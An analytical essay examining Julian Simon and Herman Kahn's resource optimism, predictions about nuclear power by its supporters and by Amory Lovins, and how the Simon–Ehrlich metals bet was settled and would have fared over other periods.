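Simon's explanation for falling prices begins with a shortage. Suppose a metal sells for $4,000 a tonne, which just covers the cost of mining the poorest ore in use. Then growing cities need more wiring, and the price rises to $6,000.

Mining companies can now make money from ores that cost $5,500 a tonne to work, so they open new mines and pay geologists to look for more. Cable makers redesign their cables to use 20% less metal, and scrap dealers strip old buildings. A chemist can raise money to develop a substitute that nobody would have paid for when the metal was cheap. This brings the price back down, perhaps to $5,500.

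At this stage, the metal still costs more than it did before the shortage. Its price falls below $4,000 only if what people learned keeps lowering costs afterwards. The mining companies may find a way to work the poor ores for $3,500, and the cable makers have no reason to go back to their old design. This knowledge outlasts the shortage, which is why Simon and Kahn claimed that solutions "usually leave us better off than if the problem had never arisen", in a passage quoted in *Notes on Julian L. Simon and Herman Kahn, "Introduction"*, a critical set of course notes.

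The word "usually" makes this an empirical claim. Most economists would agree that high prices give people a strong reason to look for a solution, but high prices don't guarantee that one exists or that it will be cheaper than what people had before. For metals, Simon could support the claim with nearly two centuries of prices.

### People, ideas and "finite" resources

Solutions come from people, and the "ultimate resource" of Simon's title was the human imagination. In *Population Growth, Natural Resources, and Future Generations*, a later chapter of the same book, he specified imagination "in a free society". Unlike a tonne of copper, a better way of refining it can be used by every refinery in the world at once. If one person in a million makes such a discovery, eight billion people will make twice as many discoveries as four billion, and everyone can use all of them. Simon also drew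 on the Danish economist Ester Boserup, who had argued that population pressure led farmers to adopt more productive methods.

Simon concedes, with his phrase about a free society, that having more people is not enough. People also need schooling and the chance to try out their ideas. Discoveries may get harder once people have made the easy ones, and then doubling the number of inventors would less than double the number of discoveries. A bigger population could still produce more ideas, but perhaps not enough to make up for the extra copper it uses.

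Simon argued that natural resources are not finite. He was referring to what a material does for people, such as copper carrying messages, rather than to the number of copper atoms in the earth. He thought nobody could count how much of this use people would eventually get, because they might use copper more efficiently, recycle it, replace it, or even fetch it from beyond the earth. David McDonagh defends him in *A Reply to Herman Daly's criticism of Julian Simon's The Ultimate Resource*, arguing that nobody can foresee what future inventors will do with a material.

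Simon compared these resources to the points in a one-inch line, which nobody can count either. But the line is still only an inch long, and a resource that nobody can measure may also have a limit. Simon's claim is most plausible for metals, which need never run out if use shrinks fast enough each year. It is harder to defend for energy, because heating water or lifting a load takes a minimum amount of energy no matter how good the engineering is. Resources for the Future's *Population and Natural Resource Adequacy* makes the familiar counterargument that endless growth would exhaust an earth with no outside supplies. Whether this matters for policy depends on how far ahead one looks.

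Friends advised Simon to concede that the planet sets some limit. He refused, partly because he did not believe it and partly because he expected opponents to exploit the concession. If he admitted that only seven billion years of energy were left, he wrote, some "doomsayer" would start calculating backwards to a shortage next year. He may have been right about his opponents, but how they would react is not evidence of how much energy is available.

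### Kahn's two centuries

Kahn thought the limits argument was wrong even for poor countries. Lincoln Gordon's *Limits to the Growth Debate* (1976) reviewed his book alongside the Club of Rome's. Kahn believed that birth rates would fall as people became richer, and that world population would level off at about 15 billion within 200 years, though in the fine print he allowed for anything from 7.5 to 30 billion. He also considered India's income per person growing for two centuries at 1% a year, which would make Indians about seven times as rich, or at 2.3%, which would make them about 94 times as rich.

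Gordon agreed with Kahn that the world was in no danger of running out of minerals other than fossil fuels. He also thought rich countries could control their worst air and water pollution for 2% or 3% of national output. But he doubted that growth would reach the poorest countries without help, since in the past they had often stayed poor while middle-income countries caught up. He thought that if birth rates in South Asia did not fall soon, the region was more likely to end up in a Malthusian trap than to reach the prosperity Kahn predicted.

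Gordon also distrusted long-term projections of any kind. He calculated that if world income per person kept growing at its recent rate of 3.1% a year, it would pass $9 million in 2276, at late-1960s prices. Kahn's calculations for India relied on compound growth, which had also made the curves in *The Limits to Growth* alarming.

### Global 2000 and The Resourceful Earth

In 1977 President Carter ordered a study of population, resources and the environment to the end of the century. More than a dozen federal agencies contributed, and *The Global 2000 Report to the President* (Barney, 1980) presented the results. According to the opening of its summary, the world in 2000 would be "more crowded, more polluted, less stable ecologically" than before if present trends continued. In *The Resourceful Earth* (1984), Simon and Kahn reprinted this summary and rewrote it with the opposite conclusions.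 Their version also began "If present trends continue", but described a world that was less polluted, more stable and "less crowded (though more populated)". By "less crowded" they meant that people would have better housing and could travel more easily.

The two books disagreed about several of the same quantities:

| Quantity | Global 2000 | The Resourceful Earth |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 6.35 billion in 2000, with growth slowing only from 1.8% to 1.7% a year | Fewer, because growth had already slowed from 2.2% in 1964–65 to 1.75% in 1983 |
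| Real price of food | Would double | Had fallen for decades and centuries |
| Farmland | Would grow by 4% by 2000 | Had grown by 16% in recent decades |
| Species | Perhaps 20% would become extinct | No evidence for such a figure |
| Carbon dioxide | Could change the climate significantly by 2050 | Too uncertain to justify expensive policies yet |

Simon and Kahn were closer on population and food prices. The world had about 6.1 billion people in 2000, and real food prices fell over the period.

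Simon and Kahn reached the opposite conclusion from Barney's team because they extended different "present trends." Barney's team held government policies fixed and projected physical quantities such as population, forests and soil, while Simon and Kahn extended prices and life expectancy, which already reflect how people responded to earlier shortages. The Heritage Foundation's *Half-Truths and Consequences* compares Barney's method to predicting that a train will hit a man standing on the track, as if he would not have the sense to jump off. The comparison is a little unfair, because Barney stated that the projections "do not predict what will occur" and hoped that they would make people change course. His team also assumed that technology would keep advancing at its existing rate.

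The row on farmland shows less disagreement than it seems to, because it compares a past increase with a future one. Barney's team expected farmers to grow 90% more food in 2000 than in 1970, mostly by raising yields, so the team did not think food supply depended on much new land.

The dispute over minerals was mainly about cost. Barney's summary states that supplies of nonfuel minerals generally looked sufficient until 2000. In the Heritage Foundation's *The "Global 2000" Juggernaut* (1983), Simon objected that the full study nevertheless projected real prices rising 5% a year, which would make these minerals about 2.7 times as expensive after 20 years.

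Simon was much less careful about species. The World Wildlife Fund had claimed that the world was losing one species every ten minutes. Simon replied that the only scientific evidence was for one a year, and that the claim was off by "a mere 5,256,000 percent". But biologists had not yet named most species, and nobody would have recorded the extinction of an unknown insect. Simon treated a minimum as an estimate of the total. He was right to ask for better evidence, but the lack of records did not show that extinctions were rare.

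### What the cornucopians valued

Simon devoted two chapters of *The Ultimate Resource II* to values. One of his strongest values was that an additional human life is usually good. In the 1960s, when he still worried about population growth, he went to India to study how to advertise birth control and calculated that countries could gain financially by preventing births. At the war memorial in 1969, he reflected that any of the children he was helping to prevent might have become a Mozart or an Einstein, or simply a person who enjoyed life. That last possibility gave him a reason to welcome more people even if they never invented anything. Simon and Kahn likewise called longer life expectancy "the fundamental human good".

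He also cared about liberty. *Julian Simon, Optimist and Critic of Env. Pessimism* reproduces a passage in which he accused the population-control movement of wanting more government "intervention in markets and family affairs". He preferred to see people "as a resource rather than a burden" and to let them pursue their own welfare under fair rules. The threat of coercion was real. Gordon reported in 1976 that India was discussing compulsory sterilisation for couples with three or more children.

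Simon and Kahn opposed any government effort to stabilise population, and they also distrusted government forecasting. Barney wanted the government to coordinate its models better, but Simon and Kahn replied that political pressure groups could manipulate official studies more easily than independent ones. Simon saw a proposed Council on Global Resources as potentially "a dangerous centralization of power".

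Simon disliked officials before he became optimistic about resources. He had studied at the University of Chicago, where the free-market economists Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek influenced him. In the early 1960s, while running a small mail-order and advertising business, he complained about the "tyranny of bureaucracy". He later promoted birth control, so these views alone did not make him a cornucopian. But they may have made him quicker to accept the evidence that population growth did no economic harm.

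### Fish, climate and other goods without a price

Simon's mechanism works best when somebody owns the resource and gains by saving some of it for later. Nobody owns a wild fish until someone catches it. Suppose 100,000 tonnes of cod live off a coast and the stock grows by 10% a year. Boats could catch 10,000 tonnes a year indefinitely, but if they catch 15,000, the stock is gone in under twelve years. The price of cod rises as the fish become scarce, but a captain who catches fewer just leaves more for rivals, so the high price attracts more boats. The cod fishery off eastern Canada had to close 24 years after its catch peaked in 1968, according to Our World in Data's *Fish and Overfishing*, and the stock has not recovered.

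In a passage reprinted by MasterResource, a free-market blog, Simon wrote that government should set general rules under which each person "pays the full price" of the costs he imposes on others. Simon and Kahn applied this idea to water, blaming its overuse on badly designed property rights. A government could apply it to fishing by limiting the total catch and giving each boat a share that its owner could sell. The owners would then gain from a larger fish stock.

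Fish farming partly supports Simon's view, because farmers own their fish. FAO's *Is the planet approaching "peak fish"?* reports that farms produced 80 million tonnes in 2016, slightly more than the 79.3 million that boats caught at sea. People found a substitute for wild fish as food, as Simon would have expected. But farming did not bring back the cod, and a measure of scarcity based only on fish prices would not reflect that loss.

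Climate change is a more serious problem for Simon's argument, because carbon dioxide has no price unless a government sets one. He and Kahn expected pollution to rise as a country industrialised, then fall once its people were rich enough to pay for cleaner air. This is reasonable for smoke, but carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere much longer and affects every country. The Royal Society's *Climate change updates report* (2017) reproduces a warning that human emissions will probably take the climate out of the fairly stable range of the last few thousand years.

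In 1984 Simon and Kahn wrote that recent changes in the climate could reasonably be seen as "normal oscillation". They opposed expensive action because so much was uncertain and any harm would come well after 2000. If carbon dioxide needed controlling, they thought the only feasible choices were to use less energy or build more nuclear plants. Simon's own principle implies a charge on emissions. But to set one before the damage is done, a government has to forecast the damage decades ahead and persuade voters and other countries to accept the cost. Simon and Kahn opposed government efforts to improve such forecasts or raise public awareness of environmental problems, so their approach would have made such a charge harder to introduce.

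### The score of Kahn and Wiener's list

Kahn also made forecasts that others could check. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright had eight experts rate them for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). According to Luke Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), each expert scored every item from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the expert wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. An item counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

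About 45% of the items passed. Albright sorted them into nine fields. In computers and communication, about 80% were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. The highest-rated items included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Among the lowest were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. The economist John Kay assesses Kahn and Wiener's forecasts similarly, and concludes that outside electronics, progress since the 1960s fell well short of what a forecaster would have expected from the earlier pace.

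Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. He admits that the sentence is ambiguous. But Kahn and Wiener also gave odds as high as 83% for a separate list of less likely innovations, so more than 83% of the main list should have come true. Their score is still hard to judge, because many of the items were vague and nobody had asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list.

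A poor record of forecasting particular inventions weakens Simon's argument less than it might seem to, because a country short of copper doesn't need every possible substitute to work. If five are under development and each has an independent 45% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. The results by field are more of a concern, because half or more of the forecasts failed in fields including materials, the environment, and biotechnology and agriculture, where a society short of metal, clean air or food would need progress.

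## What nuclear power's supporters and opponents predicted

Nuclear explosives for digging, which scored so badly on Kahn and Wiener's list, were a small part of what people hoped to get from nuclear technology. Pope describes early enthusiasts who expected nuclear aircraft and cargo ships, and fresh water from the sea. The most important hope was cheap electricity, and supporters had a fairly detailed case for it.

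### "Too cheap to meter"

In his 1954 speech to science writers, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss said that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted that great famines would end and that people would live much longer. He did not say what would generate the electricity. Critics of nuclear power assume he meant fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, which powers every commercial reactor. Some of the industry's defenders answer that he meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, and so was not making a promise about ordinary reactors.

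Strauss almost certainly meant fission. The fusion reading comes mainly from a 1980 article by the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, which cited a biographer, former AEC staff and Strauss's son. The Forum also pointed out that Strauss could not have mentioned the AEC's fusion research because it was still secret. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock checks this reading against Strauss's papers. The staff had suggested material about reactors for the speech, and Wellock found no sign that fusion was its hidden subject. A few days after the speech, reporters on *Meet the Press* asked Strauss about the remark and about power from "atomic piles", an old name for reactors. He repeated the prediction and said that the day might be "close at hand". But when he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion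 power a "very" long-range prospect.

Wellock also concludes that Strauss was speaking for himself. Strauss had told the writers that a serious government body should not make predictions, but that "as a person" he would venture a few. Utility executives quickly disowned the phrase. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. The remark is therefore good evidence of the AEC chairman's hopes, but not of the industry's expectations.

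A utility could stop metering electricity and charge a flat fee if each extra kilowatt-hour cost it almost nothing. Strauss compared this to the way people paid for water. Cheap fuel would help keep that cost low, but if customers without meters all ran electric heaters on the same winter evening, the utility would have to build more reactors, which are expensive.

### The case for building reactors

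The more careful case also started from fuel. Splitting uranium releases so much energy that a few tons could run an early reactor for a year, while a coal plant needed many trainloads, as Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* explains. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility close to major coal fields, compared nuclear and coal for a new station in Alabama. According to Resources, a magazine published by Resources for the Future, TVA expected construction to cost about the same for both, $116 per kilowatt of capacity for nuclear and $117 for coal. But it expected nuclear electricity to cost 0.24 cents per kilowatt-hour in total, compared with 0.29 cents for coal. For a station of 2,000 megawatts running 80% of the time, that difference comes to about $7 million a year. If nuclear electricity could be cheaper than coal electricity so close to the coal fields,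 it could probably be cheaper in most of the country.

These estimates were for plants that nobody had built. An earlier article in Resources noted that utilities were ordering reactors on "the calculated expectation, not the accomplished demonstration" that they would be competitive. By June 1967 TVA itself considered nuclear and fossil-fuel power about equal in cost. Supporters still expected reactors to gain an advantage over time, and an article in the IAEA's bulletin projected that fossil fuels would become much more expensive while nuclear fuel probably would not.

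Supporters also expected larger reactors to cost less per kilowatt of capacity. The plants operating in 1967 averaged about 175 megawatts, while utilities were planning new ones of about 900. If construction cost rises with the 0.7 power of capacity, a common rule of thumb for industrial plants, the larger reactor costs about 3.1 times as much but produces 5.1 times the electricity, so each kilowatt of capacity costs 39% less. Building many reactors could lower the cost further. If every doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10%, the 64th reactor costs about half as much as the first.

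It is hard to get the savings from larger reactors and the savings from experience at the same time. Builders learn most from repeating a design, which they can't do if each reactor a utility orders is much larger than the last. Invention & Technology quotes the writer James Jasper, who pointed out that from 1962 to 1972 every plant on order was larger than any in operation.

### Doubling demand and the breeder

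Supporters thought the country would need all these reactors because electricity use was doubling about every ten years. As orders arrived, the AEC kept raising its forecast of 1980 nuclear capacity. The figures below are in gigawatts (GWe), each a billion watts, about the output of one large reactor.

| Year of the AEC's forecast | Nuclear capacity expected in 1980 (GWe) |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 |
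| 1964 | 60 to 90 |
| 1966 | 80 to 110 |
| 1967 | 120 to 170, most likely about 150 |

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that in 1962 the AEC also projected about 700 GWe for 2000, which he wrote had seemed quite reasonable. Total American generating capacity was 235 GWe at the end of 1965. At 7% annual growth, it would reach about 2,500 GWe in 2000, and reactors would need to provide only 28% of that to meet the forecast. At 3%, total capacity would be about 660 GWe, less than the forecast for reactors alone. The forecast therefore depended at least as much on expected growth in electricity demand as on beliefs about reactors.

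With so many reactors, uranium might run short. Ordinary reactors mostly use uranium-235, which makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which turns into plutonium, a usable fuel, after it absorbs a neutron. Each atom that splits releases two or three neutrons, one of which must split another atom to keep the reaction going. If, on average, more than one of the others makes new fuel, the reactor, called a breeder, produces more fuel than it burns.

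Seaborg made the breeder central to *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962), the Atomic Energy Commission report that President Kennedy had requested in March of that year. In his covering letter, he wrote that "Only by the use of breeders would we really solve the problem" of supplying energy to future generations. He expected ordinary reactors to compete by 1968 where other fuels were expensive, and thought the government should now give more attention to the longer-term problem.

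Breeders could not take over quickly. Energy from Thorium's *1962 AEC Report to Kennedy on Nuclear Power* reproduces a passage in which the AEC expected early economic breeders to add no more than 3% or 4% to their stock of fuel each year. At 3.5%, the stock doubles in 20 years, but the AEC put growth in energy consumption at 6% a year, which doubles it in 12. Ordinary reactors would therefore have to make plutonium to start many of the new breeders, which gave supporters another reason to build ordinary reactors soon.

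The case for breeder reactors was a scarcity argument much like the one in *The Limits to Growth*. If the known uranium would last ordinary reactors 50 years at constant use, it would last about 21 years if use grew by 7% a year. Breeders that got 140 times as much energy from each tonne would extend that to only about 88 years. Supporters could reasonably reply that a breeder gets so much energy from uranium that even very poor ores become worth mining. But they were still subtracting projected use from an estimated stock, which Simon thought was the mistake engineers made about copper.

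In his letter to Kennedy, Seaborg also admitted that the AEC had not tried to appraise what major research might do for other sources of energy. Its comparison therefore counted the benefits of research for reactors but not for the other sources. AEC staff later modelled the whole American electricity supply over 50 years for the *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the U.S. Breeder Reactor Program*, but they cautioned that the model was at an early stage.

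Weinberg wrote in his 1994 memoir that he had become obsessed with the idea that "humankind's whole future depended on the breeder". He wanted everyone to reach the living standard of rich countries, and he thought this required cheap energy that would never run out. He had considered solar power too expensive and fusion probably impossible, though by the time of the memoir he was less sure.

Weinberg was also unusually frank about nuclear energy's drawbacks. In 1972 he called it a "Faustian bargain" in which nuclear scientists would give society an inexhaustible source of energy, and society would have to maintain institutions vigilant and long-lived enough to look after reactors and waste. He thought the bargain was worth making. An opponent could accept his description and still refuse the bargain, since few governments have lasted as long as these institutions would need to.

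### What the supporters valued

Supporters mentioned abundance more often than any other value. Seaborg, who had discovered plutonium, spoke in 1968 of its "unique promise of service to mankind". Many supporters also wanted to show, after Hiroshima, that the atom could be used for good. In his 1953 Atoms for Peace speech, President Eisenhower proposed that countries put nuclear material into an international pool, which would reduce the supply for weapons and encourage power reactors. Strauss told delegates at the United Nations that the world looked to them to spread "the bounties of the beneficent atom" (*Remarks Delivered by Lewis L. Strauss*, 1956).

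Some supporters also cared about national standing. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) describes a 1956 bill that would have required the AEC to build six large nuclear plants. One sponsor, Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, said that losing the nuclear power race to the Soviet Union would be "catastrophic". He also said the country had a moral duty to develop nuclear power and so disprove Soviet claims that Americans were warmongers. The bill passed the Senate but lost by twelve votes in the House.

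Strauss fought the bill because he suspected that Democrats wanted a nuclear version of TVA. The N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power* reported that he said "We are not engaged in a kilowatt race", though he added that the United States was ahead. He wanted private companies to build the plants, while Gore wanted the government to build them. But both men expected reactors to become economical, so their views on public ownership cannot explain the optimism. The desire to find a good use for the atom might explain it, because people on both sides of the dispute shared that desire.

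### Accidents, waste and weapons

Opponents worried most about a reactor losing its cooling water. After operators stop the chain reaction, radioactive material in the fuel continues to produce heat. This heat was fairly easy to manage in small early reactors, but the core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor weighed several hundred tons and might melt. Designers therefore added emergency systems to pump in more water.

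By 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) considered emergency cooling systems its highest safety priority, but utilities were ordering large reactors before anyone had fully tested the systems. In 1969 the AEC had only three people evaluating the designs. Calculations in 1971 suggested that steam from a hot core might keep the emergency water from reaching the parts that most needed it. The AEC was also responsible for promoting nuclear power, so opponents had good reason to doubt its reassurances.

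Opponents could also ask why reactor manufacturers needed federal protection against claims if a serious accident was so unlikely. The manufacturers had demanded that protection, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided $500 million on top of private insurance and limited total liability for each accident. Supporters could answer that insurers had no experience with reactors and could not set a sensible price. The Act shows that companies feared a huge claim, but it does not show how likely one was.

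The risk of an accident depends on the number of reactors as well as the safety of each. Suppose each reactor has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. On average, 100 reactors would then have one serious accident about every century, while 800 would have one every 12 or 13 years. Someone who believed the supporters' growth forecasts therefore had more reason to fear accidents than someone who expected the industry to stay small.

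Waste raised a different problem, because it would outlive the people who got the electricity. *Resources* warned in 1966 that by the end of the century the country would have several tens of millions of gallons of highly radioactive waste, which would take hundreds of years to decay to safe levels. Nobody had handled such waste on that scale. Supporters saw this as an engineering task that they had plenty of time to complete. Opponents thought it wrong to create the waste before anyone had shown how to store it.

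The breeder made the third worry, the spread of nuclear weapons, much more serious. It would turn plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb, into an ordinary commercial fuel. Pope reports that liberal senators who opposed an American breeder in 1983 feared proliferation. Eisenhower had a strong argument for sharing nuclear technology. He called American nuclear knowledge a "wasting asset", because other countries would acquire it anyway. If the United States shared its technology while it still led, it could demand inspections in return. Whether this made the world safer depended on how well the inspections worked and how many countries would have built reactors without help.

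### Lovins and the soft energy path

Lovins proposed the soft energy path in a 1976 *Foreign Affairs* article, "Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken?", which contrasted it with a hard path for American energy policy over the next 50 years. He explained both paths in *The Plowboy Interview*, published by Mother Earth News in late 1977. On the hard path, the country would keep expanding supply to meet projected demand. In 2000 it would have 450 to 800 reactors, 500 to 800 large coal-fired stations and at least 1,000 new coal mines.

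Lovins's soft path started from what people needed energy for. He calculated that only 8% of this energy had to be electricity, for uses such as motors, lighting and electronics. Another 58% was heat, mostly at fairly low temperatures, and most of the rest was fuel for vehicles. But electricity already supplied 13%, partly because people used it to heat buildings, which Lovins compared to "cutting butter with a chain saw".

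The waste is considerable because a power station uses three units of fuel for each unit of electricity. Suppose people need 100 units of energy and take 13 as electricity. Ignoring hydropower and smaller losses, the country uses 39 units of fuel in power stations and 87 elsewhere, or 126 in total. If electricity's share falls to 8%, the total falls to 116. If it rises to 40%, the top of Lovins's range for the hard path in 2000, the total rises to 180, though people get no more heat, light or travel.

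Lovins argued that the stations themselves were too expensive, even if cheap fuel meant that their wasted heat hardly mattered. Large ones took years to build. The owner paid interest throughout, and demand might not grow enough to need them. They also required more backup. A single 1,000-megawatt station that works 90% of the time supplies nothing the other 10%, while ten independent 100-megawatt stations, each equally reliable, supply at least 800 megawatts about 93% of the time and almost never all fail together. He also thought that at least half of an electricity bill paid for distribution and overheads, and that generating power close to its users would reduce these costs.

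His alternative combined much greater efficiency with a rapid move to solar, wind, plant fuels and existing dams. Fossil fuels, including coal burned in cleaner plants, would supply energy during the transition. According to MasterResource, his upper figure for American energy use was 95 quadrillion British thermal units in 2000, falling to 75 by 2025, about what the country was using when he wrote. In the charts that Penn State's *'Soft' and 'Hard' Energy Paths* reproduces, coal, oil and gas decline and soft technologies grow fastest after 2000.

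Many energy experts considered this hopelessly unrealistic, according to CCNR's *The Hard and Soft Energy Paths*, which takes Lovins's side. Ten critics published replies in *Soft vs hard energy paths*. Lovins himself listed serious obstacles. He wanted to rewrite more than 3,000 building codes, end fuel subsidies and raise energy prices to the cost of replacing supplies. He thought utilities could lend customers money for insulation and solar heating, and recover it through their bills. A soft path needed millions of small decisions, many by people who knew little about energy, rather than the few hundred large ones a hard path needed.

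Lovins told the magazine that the paths were "not forecasts or projections", only illustrations of what might happen. Both MasterResource, which criticises him, and CCNR treat them as forecasts. Some of his other claims clearly were forecasts. When the interviewer asked about the future of nuclear power in the United States, he replied "Oh, it's dead", and compared it to a brontosaurus that would thrash around for years before it noticed it was dead. He blamed its economics and its promoters' exaggerations.

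### Too much energy

Lovins also said that it would be "little short of disastrous" for people to discover clean, cheap and abundant energy, "because of what we would do with it". He was answering an interview question about fusion, though critics often quote the remark as his view of nuclear power. He expected fusion to be dirty, to help people make bombs, and to be yet another complicated way to generate electricity that nobody needed. Even if it turned out to be clean, he said, people would lack the discipline to use it with restraint. He wanted energy sources that met people's needs without giving them the power to do "mischief to the earth or to each other".

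The remark is less strange in context, but he meant it. Lovins saw high energy use as a sign of failure, just as heavy traffic shows that people live too far from where they want to be, so even a perfectly safe and very cheap reactor would not have satisfied him. Someone who thinks abundant energy would lift billions of people out of poverty could agree with him about every cost and accident rate and still want the reactor.

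Lovins was an environmentalist before he made energy forecasts. In 1971 he left Oxford to work for Friends of the Earth, where he campaigned against a copper mine in a Welsh national park, and he turned to energy a year or two later. His forecast that nuclear power would fail was therefore value-linked, as was Weinberg's belief that the world could not do without the breeder reactor. But Lovins's main argument was that reactors cost too much, which people who did not share his values could check.

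### Claims that could be checked

Both camps made many claims that people could test without first agreeing about values:

| Claim | Who made it | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Homes will have electricity too cheap to meter | Strauss, 1954 | Within his listeners' children's lifetimes |
| Reactors will compete where other fuels are expensive | AEC, 1962 | 1968 |
| The United States will have about 150 GWe of nuclear capacity | AEC, 1967 | 1980 |
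| It will have about 700 GWe | AEC, 1962 | 2000 |
| Reactors will generate half its electricity | Nixon, 1973 | 2000 |
| Only breeders can secure the energy supply | Seaborg, 1962 | No date |
| Large reactors may suffer serious accidents | Many opponents | No date |
| Civilian reactors will help more countries make weapons | Many opponents | No date |
| Nuclear power is commercially finished in the United States | Lovins, 1977 | The following decades |
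| On a soft path, energy use will fall after 2000 | Lovins, 1976 | 2025, if the country takes that path |

The supporters' claims are mostly easier to score because they include a number and a year. The opponents' warnings about accidents and weapons rarely included either. The two sides disagreed about how often bad accidents would happen and how many people they would harm. One bad accident would show only that such accidents can happen, which careful supporters had never denied.

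## Whether resources became scarcer: the Simon–Ehrlich bet

Ehrlich sometimes gave his warnings both a date and a probability. In a speech in Britain he said he "would take even money that England will not exist in the year 2000". Ridley, a science writer and critic of Ehrlich, dates the speech to September 1971, though in *Ehrlich's anti-human legacy* he gives 1970. Ehrlich expected the United Kingdom to be a group of poor islands with some 70 million hungry people. In 2000 it had about 59 million people and no famine.

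Even money means a probability of 50%, and such forecasts should be wrong about half the time. One miss would therefore prove little if 50% had been a sensible figure, but few people at the time would have put the probability as high as 1%. Simon offered in *Social Science Quarterly* to take the bet. An essay on Econlib (2015) quotes Ehrlich's later defence that timing means something very different to an ecologist, and replies that nobody could ever be wrong if this excuse were acceptable. The reply is fair, since Ehrlich had named the year himself.

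### The terms and the cheque

Simon also made a more serious offer, to stake $10,000 that raw materials outside government control, including grain and oil, would not become more expensive "in the long run". His opponent could choose any such material and any date more than a year away. According to Public Radio Tulsa, Paul Sabin, a historian who wrote a book about the bet, thinks Simon proposed it because his side had never attracted as much notice as Ehrlich's. Meadows wrote that Ehrlich "couldn't pass this offer up". Holdren and the ecologist John Harte joined Ehrlich, and the three chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

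On paper, they bought $200 worth of each metal at the prices of 29 September 1980. Ten years later they would price the same quantities again and adjust for inflation. If the total had risen above $1,000, Simon would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich's side would pay. These terms favoured Ehrlich in one respect, because his side could lose at most $1,000 while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

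Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy describe the contract in *Luck or insight?* (2020), reprinted by HumanProgress, a website that Tupy edits. Simon had cut the stake from $10,000 to $1,000, and Ehrlich and his partners complained about the cut. The contract also cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. Iraq invaded Kuwait about seven weeks before that date, but American forces did not attack until the following January.

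World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, and the metals became cheaper. In October 1990 Simon received a cheque from Ehrlich for $576.07, with no note (Kestenbaum, 2014). At the original stake, it would have been for $5,760.70.

### How far the prices fell

Dividing the $576.07 cheque by the basket's 1980 price of $1,000 gives a real fall of 57.6%, but Pooley and Tupy say that the real price fell by 36%. The two figures probably differ because they use dollars of different years. American consumer prices rose by about 58.6% between 1980 and 1990, so metals that had kept their real price would have cost $1,586 in 1990. If the cheque covered the shortfall in 1990 dollars, the metals cost about $1,010 (1,586 − 576), and the real fall was 36% (576/1,586). The real fall was 57.6% only if the cheque covered the shortfall in 1980 dollars.

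The individual metals fit the lower figure much better. Hannah Ritchie's data in *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025) show that real prices fell by more than 60% for tin and tungsten, by 20% to 24% for copper, and only slightly for nickel and chromium. Even if tin and tungsten had fallen by 100% and copper by 24%, nickel and chromium would have had to fall by an average of 32% for the five metals to average 57.6%. Ritchie uses annual average prices, while the contract used September prices, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

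If 36% is right, the basket cost almost the same in dollars in 1990 as in 1980, and Simon won only because of the inflation adjustment. Without it, Ehrlich would have won about $10. The adjustment was in the contract, and it was sensible, because a metal whose price rises more slowly than other prices has become relatively cheaper.

Accounts also disagree about how many of the five metals fell in price before adjustment for inflation. Marketplace (2025), Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (2025) and Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski's *Luck or skill?* (2010) say that all five did, which is almost certainly a mistake. The best count is three. With inflation of 58.6%, a metal's nominal price falls only if its real price falls by more than 37%. By Ritchie's figures, copper must have risen by at least 20% in nominal terms, and nickel by more. Tin fell from $8.72 to $3.88 a pound,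 and tungsten also fell. Chromium is less clear, because the prices usually quoted for the bet, $3.90 and $3.70 a pound, give a small nominal fall but a real fall of 40%, much more than Ritchie's series shows.

### Other decades, other winners

The economist David Henderson notes on Econlib that Simon always admitted he could lose. Several economists have since checked how the same bet would have turned out over other years to see how lucky he was.

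Kiel and colleagues used prices from the US Geological Survey, adjusted for consumer inflation. For each starting year from 1900, they calculated how the real cost of a basket with equal dollar amounts of the five metals changed over the next 10 and 25 years. Pooley and Tupy did the same for ten-year periods up to 2019, but measured the basket's cost in hours of blue-collar work, known as a time price. They then repeated the calculation without the years in which the United States was at war. Ritchie looked at each metal separately, decade by decade.

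| Who reran the bet | Measure | Periods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Real price | 99 of ten years | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | Real price | 84 of 25 years | Ehrlich wins 59.5% |
| Pooley and Tupy | Time price | 110 of ten years | Simon wins 54.2% |
| Pooley and Tupy | Time price, without war years | 73 of ten years | Simon wins 69.9% |
| Our World in Data | Real price, each metal separately | Decades since 1900 | About even |

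People often quote slightly lower figures for Ehrlich, 61.2% of 98 ten-year periods and 59.0% of 83 longer ones, from a working paper whose data stopped in 2007 (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski 2009). The published version added one more year, which raised Ehrlich's average gain over ten years from 10.5% to 12.8%. For one extra period to raise the average of 99 that much, the basket's real price must have more than tripled between 1998 and 2008.

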